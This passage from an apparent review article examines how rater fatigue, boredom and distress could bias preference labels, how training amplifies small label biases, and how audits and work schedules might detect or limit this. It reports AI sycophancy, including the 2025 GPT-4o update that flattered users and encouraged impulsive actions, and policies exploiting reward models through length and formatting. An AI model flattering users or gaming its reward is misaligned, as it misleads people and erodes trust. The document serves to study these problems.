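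Ghafouri and colleagues divided the raters at the median ratio into a more consistent half and a less consistent half, then repeatedly drew five raters at a time from each half and from the whole group. A request counted as harmful if most of the five placed it on the harmful side of 50 points. Compared with drawing from the whole group, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Ghafouri and colleagues report these counts in the appendix but don't explain how they relate to the 18.6%.

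Changing the group in either direction therefore flipped some verdicts, as expected for requests that divide opinion. If 55% of raters consider a request harmful, a random panel of five will call it harmful 59% of the time, and two such panels will disagree almost half the time. Drawing many panels averages out much of this randomness, but the researchers would still need to remove raters at random and count the flips to know how many of the changes were due to inconsistency.

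The higher average scores of the more consistent half are better established than the flips, but the cause of the higher scores is unclear. Age, education, politics and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation in the ratio, which differed more between themes than between raters. This is evidence against a fixed group of bad raters, but it isn't evidence of fatigue, because the researchers did not measure how long anyone had been working and the difference between themes may reflect how varied the requests in each theme were.

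### A hypothesis about distressed raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose auditing rater state directly. They define *rater state shift* as a sustained, systematic change in a rater's condition during labelling, caused by the work or by wider pressures. Such a shift matters for training when it changes the recorded choice.

The comforting answers that they expect distressed raters to favour acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation, mirror the user's emotion and delay advice. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions:

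1. Raters will prefer unconditional validation more as their cumulative exposure to distressing content grows.
2. Affected models will use this comforting style most on prompts about trauma or loneliness and least on neutral questions.
3. Models whose raters worked under different conditions will differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. On prompts about distress, affected models will offer more validation relative to advice or redirection.
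5. On borderline safety prompts, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, affected models will give support more often and formulaic refusals less often.

Only the first prediction is about raters, and testing it requires records that companies keep private. The other four are about the output of finished models, whose style could have other causes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that a company might deliberately make a model emotionally engaging, or change its tone with later training or hidden instructions.

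Since data sets don't record how raters feel, proposed audits use indirect measures, or *proxies*. An auditor could calculate the share of sensitive prompts among those a rater had recently seen. Timestamps would give the length of sessions and the gaps between judgments. The auditor could also look for sudden changes in the labels when a company revised its instructions or switched models. The hypothesis that raters' state affects their preferences would lose support if those preferences stayed stable after the auditor had allowed for topic, model version and instructions.

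They also plan a pilot study of three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. It would collect five responses from each version to each of 200 prompts, 3,000 in all, and check whether software can measure the comforting style reliably. The pilot can't test whether distressed raters caused that style, partly because GPT-4o rated the newly generated comparisons used in the model's preference training. The paper reports no measured effect of distress on any label, and its proposed audit of raters has not yet been done.

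### An audit that could detect a change

The same approach would work for fatigue and boredom. For each comparison, the auditor needs to know who made it, when, and what the rater had seen before. The software should also place responses on random sides, and show pairs in random order so that harder prompts late in a session aren't mistaken for a change in the rater.

Take list formatting as the style. Let S be 1 if only response A has a list, −1 if only B does, and 0 if they match. Let C be the difference in content quality, based on independent checks, and let T run from 0 at the start of a session to 1 at the end. Finally, let E be the share of the last 20 responses that contained a list, minus the usual share. The model is then

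log-odds of choosing A = side preference + (content weight × C) + (style weight × S)

content weight = rater's usual content weight + a × T

style weight = rater's usual style weight + b × T + d × E

Here "usual" means at the start of a session, after typical exposure to lists. Each rater has their own usual weights, like the separate baselines in the Bing analysis. If fresh raters like both good content and lists, the estimates of a, b and d distinguish the main possibilities.

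| What happens to raters | a (content × position) | b (style × position) | d (style × recent exposure) |
|---|---|---|---|
| They choose more randomly | Negative | Negative, in proportion | Zero |
| They check content less | Negative | Zero | Zero |
| They come to like lists more as they work | Zero | Positive | Zero |
| They want a change from lists | Zero | Zero | Negative |
| They grow fond of lists by seeing them | Zero | Zero | Positive |

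An audit that leaves out recent exposure could miss a real effect. Suppose a rater starts with a style weight of 0.2 for lists, and so picks the list 55% of the time when content is equal. By the end of the session, the weight would have risen to 0.4, and the rater would have picked the list 60% of the time. But 90% of recent responses have contained lists, compared with the usual 50%, and the rater wants a change. If d, the coefficient on recent exposure, is −0.6, this lowers the weight by 0.24, to 0.16, and the rater picks the list 54% of the time. Without the exposure term, the auditor would conclude that almost nothing had changed.

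Random order alone is a weak test of how exposure to lists affects ratings. If half of all responses contain lists, the share among the last 20 a rater saw will usually be between about 40% and 60%, so the auditor will rarely see how raters respond to a long run of lists. A better test would assign some batches with few lists and others with many, and randomize the order within each batch.

Auditors need timestamps to separate changes within a session from changes between days. In a related task, described in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled uses of antithesis in research papers as annoying or not. One of them labelled 5.6% of the uses in recent papers as annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second. The rate was flat within each batch, and the person had labelled the batches on different days. An auditor who looked only at the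 overall order of the labels would have seen a steady rise and might have blamed fatigue.

The items in that study appeared in random order, so the shift affected all groups of papers similarly and had little effect on comparisons between them. Random order helps less with preference data. If raters come to like lists more as they work, shuffling the pairs spreads the change evenly across the data set, but the average preference for lists is still higher than it would be among fresh raters.

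The same study also checked for drift with hidden repeats. Its two raters each labelled 80 items a second time, and one gave the same label to 61 and the other to 67. Few labels changed to or from "annoying", with no clear drift in either direction. In preference labelling, an auditor could show a rater the same pair early and late in a session, so that differences between pairs couldn't explain a changed choice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater.

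Close comparisons don't work well as repeated items, though. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* found "slightly better" judgments so inconsistent that it used only the "much better" ones to test models. But an audit can't discard all the close comparisons, because style is most likely to decide the choice when the content is nearly equal.

Auditors should also keep different rounds of labelling separate. *WarBias* (2026), which presents a set of sentences for testing stereotypes about displaced people and veterans, reports rejection rates and working times by position in the session. Preference data sets need the same kind of table. But 90.5% of verdicts were acceptances in the first round, which involved 16 people, compared with 47.8% in the second, which involved 34. A difference that large between rounds could easily hide any effect of fatigue.

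### How many comparisons the audit needs

Small effects require large samples. Suppose raters choose a certain style 52.4% of the time, about the preference Juzek and Ward found for chatbots' overused words. To distinguish this from an even split, the number of independent comparisons must be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.024² ≈ 3,400

The 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80% (80% power). The 0.25 is the variance of a choice between two equally likely options, and the 0.024 is the difference from 50%.

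But a preference of 52.4% could be a lasting taste. To detect a change in rater state, the auditor has to compare early labels with late ones, and both groups contain random error. Detecting a difference of 2.4 percentage points between the first and second halves of sessions takes about 6,800 comparisons in each half, or 13,600 in total. If the preference changes steadily, that difference corresponds to a change of about 4.8 points over the whole session.

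Only pairs that differ in the style count towards these totals. If a third of pairs contain exactly one response with a list, the early–late comparison needs about 41,000 pairs. An auditor who tests 20 styles at the 5% level can expect one false alarm even if nothing has changed, so auditors should choose a few styles in advance.

Labels from the same rater are also not independent. For a simple average, the auditor must multiply the required number by

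1 + (labels per rater − 1) × correlation between labels from the same rater

If each rater gives 100 labels and the correlation between labels from the same rater is just 0.02, the number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 2.98, from 3,400 to about 10,100. Comparing each rater's early and late labels removes lasting differences in taste, but raters may also differ in how much they change. If that change typically varies by 5 percentage points from rater to rater, and each rater gives 100 labels in each half, the number of comparisons needed per half rises from 6,800 to about 10,200.

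Shared working conditions can reduce the effective sample much further. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters, in groups of 200, who each contribute one label. If the correlation within each group is 0.1, the labels carry only as much information as 48 independent ones. They chose that correlation for illustration, since nobody has measured it among preference raters. An audit that covers several vendors or shifts would be more informative than one that collects more labels from the same group.

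### Which public data sets have the necessary fields

Several public data sets are large enough, at least before allowing for clustering. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four labels each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. Zhang, Wang and colleagues released the individual labels for both; earlier versions gave only combined results. An auditor needs these individual labels, but must also know which ones came from the same person and in what order. Ghafouri and colleagues report that widely used preference data sets lack the repeated items, alternative wordings or timing information needed for such checks.

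The arena data sets come closer to tracking individual raters over time. LMSYS (2023), the group that created the site now called LMArena, released 33,000 conversations with an anonymous user ID and a timestamp for each vote. The 2025 release records the order of votes within a session, but LMArena's list of its main fields includes no ID linking one person's sessions.

| What the audit needs | 2023 release (33,000 conversations) | 2025 release (140,000 conversations) |
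|---|---|---|
| Votes from the same person | User ID | Session ID, for one session at a time |
| Order of votes | Timestamp | Place in the session |
| Style of each response | Auditor can measure it from the text | Formatting and length counts included |
| What the voter had recently seen | Earlier votes by the same user | Earlier votes in the same session |
| Random order of prompts | No | No |

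An auditor could use either release to test whether formatting influences votes differently later in a session. The 2025 data include about 42,000 votes cast after the first in a session. But arena users write their own prompts and decide when to stop, so later votes could differ because of the conversation or because some users have left. Arena users are also volunteers, and most cast only one vote per session, so their votes provide little evidence about how paid raters judge after hours of work.

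Commercial labelling platforms are better placed to run the audit. They need to record who made each label to pay and check raters, and many could add timestamps and shuffle the pairs at little cost. Measuring content quality would cost the most, because someone other than the original rater has to check the answers.

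## How a small bias in labels grows during training

A preference too slight for most audits to detect can still change how a model writes. If raters choose a certain style 52.4% of the time, a model trained on their labels may use it much more often than it did before. Training favors responses that score well, so a small but consistent advantage can determine which of several similar responses the policy learns to produce. The size of the increase depends largely on the KL coefficient, β, and on how often the starting model already uses the style.

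### From three points to a change in style

In the earlier example from Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, a change in some raters' state moves the average preference by 3 percentage points, so raters as a whole choose the favoured kind of response on 53% of evenly matched pairs. A reward model that fits this rate exactly must score it higher by

gap = log(0.53 / 0.47) ≈ 0.12

The 3-point shift is illustrative, since nobody has measured it.

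Now suppose that responses differ only in whether they have the favoured style. The starting model uses it in a share s₀ of responses, and the policy can choose a new share, s. Training then maximizes

s × gap − β × [s × log(s / s₀) + (1 − s) × log((1 − s) / (1 − s₀))]

The first part is the average reward from the style, and the bracket is the KL divergence from the starting model. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best share:

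log-odds of the style after training = log-odds before training + gap / β

Training therefore multiplies the odds of the style by exp(gap / β). With a gap of 0.12, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 at β = 0.1, 11 at β = 0.05 and about 400 at β = 0.02. At β = 1, the factor would be 1.13, which equals the odds with which raters chose the style. Training at β = 0.05 has the same effect as multiplying by those odds 20 times.

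Juzek and Ward found a 52.4% preference for chatbots' overused words, which corresponds to a gap of 0.096. This table shows how common such a style would become, all else equal.

| Share of starting responses with the style | After training at β = 0.1 | At β = 0.05 | At β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% | 55% |
| 10% | 23% | 43% | 93% |
| 50% | 72% | 87% | 99% |

A developer can also use a reward model without further training, by drawing N responses from a model and keeping the one with the highest score (*best-of-N selection*). If a tenth of responses have the favoured style and all would otherwise score the same, a styled response wins whenever at least one appears among the N. With N = 8, that happens 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57% of the time, however small the style's advantage in score.

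Exact ties are rare, though. If the responses' other scores vary at random with a standard deviation of 1, best-of-8 selection with a gap of 0.096 raises the style's share only from 10% to about 11%. This variation doesn't change the result of the formula for the trained policy, as long as it is unrelated to the style, because it affects responses with and without the style equally.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

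The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution*. The table uses scores on the Bradley–Terry scale, where a gap of 0.096 means a 52.4% preference. OpenAI's published coefficients of 0.05 and 0.02 match two of the columns, but a developer who doubles all the scores before optimizing would get the results in the β = 0.05 column by setting β to 0.1.

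The formula also describes the best possible policy, which real training only approximates. Developers may stop early, and a policy with limited capacity may be unable to change one habit without changing others. The reward model can also add error because it has to fit many pairs at once, and it may learn a larger or smaller gap than the labels imply. Bharadwaj and colleagues found reward models that favoured features people slightly disliked, so the error can even reverse the bias.

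Averages over prompts can also mislead. Suppose the starting model uses a style in 20% of its responses on half of all prompts and never on the other half. The overall share is 10%, as in the middle row of the table. But at β = 0.02 the style would reach only 48% of all responses, not 93%, because the policy can't amplify the style on prompts where the starting model never produces it.

Training also magnifies uncertainty in the measured preference. Juzek and Ward's published figures are compatible with a true preference of about 49% to 55%. For a style with a starting share of 10%, the final share would be between 7% and 45% at β = 0.1, and between 2% and almost 100% at β = 0.02. The calculation shows that a 52.4% preference could matter a great deal, but these ranges are too wide to predict how much chatbot vocabulary it would produce.

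Using the formula backwards, to infer raters' preferences from how much more common a word became, can mislead, as one word in Juzek and Ward's study shows. "Nuanced" became 85 times as common in the tuned Llama model, about what a 52.4% preference would produce at β = 0.02. Yet participants chose the versions containing "nuanced" only 46.6% of the time, which should have made the word rarer. Either the model's original raters had different tastes, or the word spread for some other reason, such as the examples used in an earlier stage of tuning.

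### When a bias grows and when it does not

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general condition for growth. They study sycophancy in the sense of agreeing with a user's false belief, but their theorem applies to any feature of a response. Optimization makes a feature more common on a prompt only if, among the starting model's responses, the feature has a positive covariance with exp(reward / β). (In their paper, β stands for the inverse of the KL coefficient, so a larger value there means harder optimization. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write λ for the coefficient itself.)

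For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the change in its share is

share with × share without × (average exp(reward / β) with − average without) / overall average

Under weak optimization, this is approximately

share with × share without × difference in average reward / β

The labels affect this difference in average reward only through *mixed pairs*, in which one response has the feature and the other lacks it. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, the difference equals the raters' log-odds of choosing the response with the feature, averaged over mixed pairs.

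To test the condition, Shapira and colleagues added either a mistaken guess by the user or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" to factual questions. For each prompt, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. They scored all 128 with open reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the corrections.

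The researchers then applied best-of-N selection to responses from a different model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward was higher for agreement and fell on prompts where it was higher for correction. This is good evidence for the theorem's central claim, because the direction of the change depended on the reward.

The measured reward differences may partly reflect style rather than agreement. Shapira and colleagues used different instructions to produce the two sets of responses, and they acknowledge that the agreeing responses may have sounded more assertive or encouraging. They did not control for length or intensity of sentiment.

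The theorem also shows that weak optimization barely spreads a bias toward a style the starting model almost never uses, because the product of the two shares is then close to zero. If bored raters developed equally strong tastes for lists and for strange metaphors, lists would spread much further at first, because models already write them often. Strong optimization can spread a rare style too, as the first row of the table shows.

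A few high-scoring responses in other styles can also limit the growth of a favoured style. Suppose that every response in the favoured style scores 1, while 99% of the others score 0 and 1% score 3. The favoured style has the higher average score. If it starts at 10% of responses, it grows to 20% at β = 1 but only 14% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.2 it almost disappears, because the policy concentrates on the rare responses that score 3. Harder optimization (a lower β) can therefore reverse a bias when better content is available and the reward model scores it higher.

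A style can win most mixed pairs without having a higher average reward. Suppose 90% of styled responses win 60% of their comparisons, while the other 10% contain an obvious blunder and win only 1%. Styled responses then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but their average log-odds are −0.09, so very weak optimization makes the style slightly rarer. At the coefficients in the table, the policy would learn to avoid the blunders, and the style would still spread.

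Shapira and colleagues construct another exception, in which the Bradley–Terry model can't represent the raters' choices. The average log-odds favour one group of responses by 0.32, but the fitted reward puts that group 0.07 lower. Labels from raters in different states could cause this kind of misfit, because an average of several Bradley–Terry preferences is generally not a Bradley–Terry preference.

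Some styles also stay the same in actual training runs. When Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a recent open reward model at β = 0.02, the confidence expressed in its answers stayed at its original level. A low β allows any style that the reward favours to grow, but doesn't cause growth by itself.

### How a taste for typical text narrows the output

Typicality bias has a special effect because it rewards exactly the responses that the starting model already finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues derive this from their formula for the score, in which the typicality weight, α, multiplies the log-probability of the response. If the starting model supplies that probability, the best policy is

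policy probability ∝ starting probability × exp(score / β)

= starting probability^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

The noise in their model depends only on the prompt, so it cancels out. Any positive α makes the exponent greater than 1, which *sharpens* the distribution by making likely responses likelier and unlikely ones rarer. Suppose two jokes are equally funny, but the starting model produces the first twice as often as the second. With an exponent of 3, the policy produces the first eight times as often as the second.

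Sharpening matters most when many responses are equally good, as with jokes, stories and poems. Extreme sharpening leads to *mode collapse*, in which a model gives nearly the same answer every time. In an example from Zhang, Yu and colleagues, a tuned model received five separate requests for a joke about cars and answered each with the same pun about a fork in the road.

For responses of equal length, their measured α of 0.57 must be divided by the number of tokens per response before it is used in the formula. The researchers estimated α from the average log-probability per *token* (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response, which is that average multiplied by the number of tokens. Without the division, the formula would give exponents that are too large, 6.7 at β = 0.1 and 29.5 at β = 0.02.

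| Length of response | Exponent at β = 0.1 | Exponent at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 1.29 | 2.43 |
| 200 tokens | 1.03 | 1.14 |

The corrected effect is much smaller. If one 200-token response starts out 1,000 times as likely as another, it becomes about 1,200 times as likely at β = 0.1 and 2,700 times at β = 0.02. Shorter responses, such as one-line jokes, change more. These figures assume that α is the same at every length, which the researchers did not test. They also assume that policy training starts from the base model used to measure typicality, but developers usually start from a model they have already tuned on example answers.

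Typicality bias is only one possible cause of repetitive output. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, review evidence that some models lose most of their variety while learning from example answers, before any preference training. In one study they cite, preference training reduced variety in summaries but did not meaningfully change variety in instruction following.

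Skobelev and colleagues' own experiments show that a lack of variety is not inevitable. They measured how often two responses to the same prompt matched or resembled each other, compared with human responses. On programming problems, models ranged from 26% less repetitive than people to 64% more. Training on more human examples brought models closer to the human level, whether they started above or below it. The experiments did not include training on preference labels, so they don't test the sharpening formula.

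### Measured growth in length and formatting

Early work on this problem studied *reward overoptimization*, in which a policy's score keeps improving after its responses have begun to get worse. In experiments summarized by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and optimized a policy against an imperfect copy of it. The copy's score kept rising after the gold score started to fall. Later researchers found similar behaviour in methods that don't use a reward model.

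Length is the most familiar stylistic trait to grow this way. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, with GRPO, which compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On a standard set of test prompts, the average response grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A modified method raised the model's quality score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average response at 1,178 tokens.

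Some of that growth may come from the training method rather than from a preference for length. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) discusses a flaw in GRPO, which gives each long response a weaker push during training than a short one. GRPO therefore discourages long bad responses less than short bad ones, so a model may become wordier even if no rater preferred a longer answer.

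Testing a reward model before training doesn't reliably reveal how much a policy will exploit it. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), a paper on a reasoning model, reports that the models used as judges preferred longer outputs regardless of the quality of the reasoning. Corrections made before training often failed once it began. The policy produces new responses as it learns, and these can expose weaknesses that the original test responses did not.

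In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) planted a formatting bias in preference labels and traced it through to the policy. They took pairs labelled by GPT-4, removed every example containing the format they were studying, and added a few pairs in which a formatted response always beat an otherwise identical plain one. They then trained reward models on the mixture.

| Share of added pairs | How often the reward model preferred bold text | How often it preferred lists |
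|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The few added pairs were labeled with perfect consistency, and nothing else in the data gave the reward model direct evidence about the format. The experiment therefore shows that a reward model can learn a strong style preference from very few pairs if no others contradict it. A style that rarely appears in the data comes closest to this situation. The experiment doesn't show that a handful of tired raters can outweigh thousands of rested ones.

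The researchers next trained policies with *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which learns directly from labelled pairs. To make the pairs, the reward models picked the best and worst of five responses to each prompt. At β = 0.1, bold text and lists became more common in every policy. This happened even with the reward model whose training data contained neither format, partly because the starting model already used both heavily.

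Policies that kept generating new responses for the reward model to judge became more biased than those trained on one fixed batch. After a single round with 20,000 prompts, a policy was about as biased as one trained on a fixed set of 60,000, and two more rounds increased the bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues found a similar increase in bias with PPO, another reinforcement-learning method.

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, planted biases of a more realistic size. They signed each response with a name and simulated 60 raters who differed in how strongly they favoured certain kinds of name. The bias averaged about 1 unit of log-odds, so a response with a favoured name would beat an equally good response without one 73% of the time. After ordinary DPO, a policy that began with an even split gave the favoured names a probability of 0.96.

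Ferrara and colleagues also explain why differences between raters matter less than the biases they share. The policy isn't told who judged each pair, so it can reproduce only the raters' average bias, which it does by treating the favoured feature as part of a good answer. Researchers can't tell from the labels alone whether every rater is biased towards a feature or the feature really makes answers better, because both produce the same choices.

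They also trained policies on MultiPref, whose labels come from 227 real raters, and ordinary DPO made the responses longer. This experiment is closer to normal preference labelling than the ones with planted names. But none of the experiments varied a rater's state, so they support only the later steps, from a bias in the labels to a bias in the output.

### The GPT-4o update of 2025

Something similar happened to a widely used model in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it three days later.

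The GPT‑4o update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses, so it probably amplified the shift. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

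An invented example shows how a modest change in the mix of reward signals can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the main signal scores an agreeable tone 0.05 lower than a neutral one, while user feedback scores it 0.15 higher. If user feedback makes up 20% of the reward, the combined gap is −0.01. At 30%, it is +0.01. With β at 0.02, training would cut the odds of the agreeable tone by about 40% in the first case and raise them by about 65% in the second.

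OpenAI's checks did not stop the release. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The user trial relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings, so it could easily have had the same bias as the feedback that helped train the model.

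The episode involved feedback from users, not fatigue or boredom among paid raters. Users rated responses in their own conversations, where agreement could please them directly. OpenAI also called its account an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the new signal. The case makes it plausible that a preference in feedback can visibly change a deployed model, but it provides no evidence about how raters' preferences change during a shift.

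### What happens over repeated rounds

Developers can collect new labels on a newly trained policy's responses and train again. If each round starts from the previous round's policy, the effects multiply. A style that begins at 10% and keeps a gap of 0.096 would reach 23% after one round at β = 0.1, 43% after two and 66% after three. Two rounds at β = 0.1 have the same effect as one at β = 0.05, because the KL penalty in the second round no longer holds the policy close to the original model.

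The repeated rounds in *From Lists to Emojis* fit this pattern, since the researchers updated the starting point each time and the bias kept growing. But a fixed reward model supplied all the judgments. With human raters, the gap could change as a style becomes more common. Any account of how it would change is inference, because none of these experiments collected new human labels after each round.

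If raters favour what they see most often, a common style gains an advantage, becomes more common and then gains a larger advantage. If they favour novelty, a style loses its appeal as it spreads. In a simple model of both cases, the gap is zero when half of all responses have the style, and its size approaches 0.1 as the share approaches 0% or 100%. The gap favours the more common option if raters like the familiar, and the rarer one if they like novelty. The following results assume that each policy becomes the next starting model.

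| Round | Raters favour the familiar (β = 0.05) | Raters favour novelty (β = 0.05) | Raters favour novelty (β = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 50% | 36% |
| 2 | 83% | 50% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 50% | 24% |
| 4 | 99% | 50% | 81% |

When raters prefer the familiar style, a style that starts with a modest majority takes over almost completely. A style that began at 40% would nearly vanish for the same reason, so the outcome depends on which style was ahead at the start. Keeping the original model as the reference in every round would limit the growth, and the familiar style in this example would then level off at 87%.

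A taste for novelty can restore balance, but if optimization is too strong, as at β = 0.02, each round overshoots and the style swings between common and rare. Real swings would probably be smaller, because developers may reuse old labels and raters take time to get used to a new style. If raters' liking for a style rises and then falls, as described earlier, they might help it spread for several rounds before turning against it.

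Raters who are tired of a style may have little chance to reject it once most responses have it. If 93% of responses have the style and the software pairs them at random, only 13% of pairs contain one response with it and one without. At 99%, the figure is 2%. In the other pairs, the raters' boredom with the style doesn't affect the labels.

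## Breaks, session limits, task variety and pay

Training can amplify a slight preference, so it is worth trying to prevent one from forming while raters work. Developers can change when raters rest, how long they work, the order of what they judge and how they are paid. Researchers have tested several such changes, mostly with crowdworkers and exam scorers. They measured how long people stayed, how fast they worked and how accurate they were, but not how much style influenced their choices.

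### Short breaks keep some workers longer

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues, 2013) tested short diversions meant to relieve boredom and fatigue among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. One was a game in which workers could gamble part of their earnings at fair odds, and the other was a comic. A control group had no breaks. The researchers kept pay equal across the groups and prepared at least an hour of work for each person.

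They tested the breaks on three jobs: rating Wikipedia articles, merging entries in a database and identifying the subjects of images. Each combination of job and break had 30 workers, for a total of 270. Workers could leave whenever they liked, so the main outcome was how much work they chose to do. The multiples below come from the published regression coefficients.

| Job | Work done with the game, relative to no breaks | Work done with the comic, relative to no breaks |
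|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 3.0 times | 4.6 times |
| Merging database entries | 1.3 times (could be chance) | 2.8 times |
| Identifying images | 0.5 times | 1.5 times (could be chance) |

The researchers suggest that breaks work best when they resemble the job. Identifying an image takes so little effort that the game may have been just a distraction.

Speed and accuracy improved slightly with breaks, but the differences could be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain. If accuracy typically varied by 10 percentage points from worker to worker, a comparison between groups of 30 could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more.

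Dai, one of the four researchers, published *Crowdsourcing Workflows With Microdiversions* with colleagues in 2015. According to a reader's notes on the paper, workers on the same three jobs got either a dice game or a story instalment roughly every ten minutes, and could skip it. Both diversions raised retention by about 20% among people rating Wikipedia articles. On the database job, the story helped about as much, but the game had no effect. On the image job, retention fell at first and rose later. The diversions did not affect accuracy on any job. The two studies' tasks and results are so similar that they may share data, so they only weakly confirm each other.

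Higher retention could make a style bias worse. Suppose the influence of style starts at zero and grows steadily during a session. If breaks lead people to stay twice as long but don't slow that growth, the average influence across their labels doubles. Without breaks, the most bored workers might have left before producing those later labels. A developer who adds breaks should therefore keep the amount of work per person fixed until there is evidence that later labels are as good as early ones.

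Preference raters spend their day reading, so a break spent reading a story or comic may not rest them much. The extra reading may also affect which styles seem fresh or familiar to them. A walk or another break without reading avoids both problems, though nobody has compared the two kinds of break in preference labelling.

### Shorter sessions help exam scorers

The best evidence on session length comes from Ling and colleagues, who compared four work schedules for exam raters. The raters scored about 14,000 spoken answers, 5,446 of which already had an agreed "true" score. Those who worked shorter days or shorter sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in two-hour sessions.

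This experiment measured quality, which the micro-break studies could barely do. But overall accuracy was high under every schedule, which left little room for improvement. Exam scorers also judge one answer at a time, so short sessions may help partly by reducing drift in leniency. That drift would cancel out when a rater compares two answers side by side.

Some projects set limits without testing them. For *BanglaMemeX* (2026), a data set of 3,000 Bangla memes, annotators worked six to seven hours a day in blocks of 45 to 50 minutes, with a compulsory break of 10 to 15 minutes away from the labelling software after each block. The project also set a soft limit of 40 to 50 memes a day, because annotators in a trial phase said that beyond this they became less attentive and found sarcasm and offensiveness harder to judge. These reports may be accurate, but the project did not compare labels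 made with and without the limit.

Thomas and colleagues also suggest limiting how many documents a rater labels in one session or one day. On a platform like Microsoft's, such a limit might not reduce the rater's total work. Workers there used an average of 2.14 applications a day, each a separate job with its own instructions and interface, and just 28% used only one. A rater who reaches the limit in one application can switch to another, and may return the next day no better rested.

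A project can instead watch for signs of fatigue and end the session when they appear, but speed alone is an unreliable reason to stop someone. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), participants compared 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words each, and the researchers logged how long each pair took, in order. One participant worked fast enough to raise concerns about inattention, but the researchers kept that person's ratings because they considered them valid and stable.

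Repeated answers may be another warning sign. In the tweet study by Abdulmumin and colleagues, long runs of identical labels became more common from the fifth batch, around the time agreement fell most steeply. In preference labelling, repeatedly choosing the same side of the screen would reveal a rater who had stopped reading, but not one who still looked at both responses and chose the tidier one.

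### Task order affects speed more than quality

Varying the work might relieve boredom, but people need time to adjust to each change. In *Chain Reactions* (2016), Cai, Iqbal and Teevan studied this with crowdworkers who edited sentences. The edits ranged from simple ones, such as deleting a repeated word, to demanding ones, such as paraphrasing a sentence for a five-year-old.

In the first of three experiments, 183 people made three edits in a row. Some made the same kind of edit to three sentences, and others made three kinds of edit to one sentence. The last simple edit took 14.9 seconds after edits of the same kind and 18.5 seconds after different kinds. For demanding edits, order did not detectably affect speed, but people rated the last one less mentally taxing if they had already worked on the same sentence (3.85 versus 4.95).

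The second experiment, with 173 people, varied the difficulty of the earlier edits. The final edit took 46 seconds after edits of similar difficulty, 61 seconds after easier or harder ones and 65 seconds with no earlier edits. In the third experiment, 201 people paraphrased a sentence as their final task. Those who had first done two moderately difficult tasks on the same sentence began typing after 16 seconds, compared with 47 seconds for those who had done no earlier tasks.

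None of the experiments found a difference in quality. The median chain of tasks lasted only 132 seconds, so the results describe how people warm up. They don't show how people tire, and they provide little evidence about boredom.

If a few pairs with the same prompt are kept together, a preference rater has to understand the question only once. But Thomas and colleagues recommend mixing search queries within a session, which makes it easier for raters to judge each document afresh instead of adjusting from the last one. Hess and colleagues also suspected that choosing repeatedly among the same few options had tired or bored people in an older survey. A reasonable compromise is to show two or three pairs per prompt and then move to a new topic.

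### Why the Bing figures don't show that switching harms accuracy

Records from Microsoft's labelling platform seem to be evidence against task variety. Thomas and colleagues examined over 300 million small tasks completed by more than 100,000 people across almost 3,000 applications. Accuracy on questions with known answers was 0.3% lower for each additional application a worker used that day, so a person who used five applications would be about 1.2% less accurate than a person who used one. Agreement with other workers fell by 0.06% for each additional application.

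Poor work may cause workers to switch applications, rather than the other way around. The platform can block workers whose accuracy falls below a threshold, and a blocked worker who wants to keep earning has to find another application. For every five applications a worker tried, the number that blocked them rose by about one. Others may leave a job before the platform blocks them because they sense that they are doing badly.

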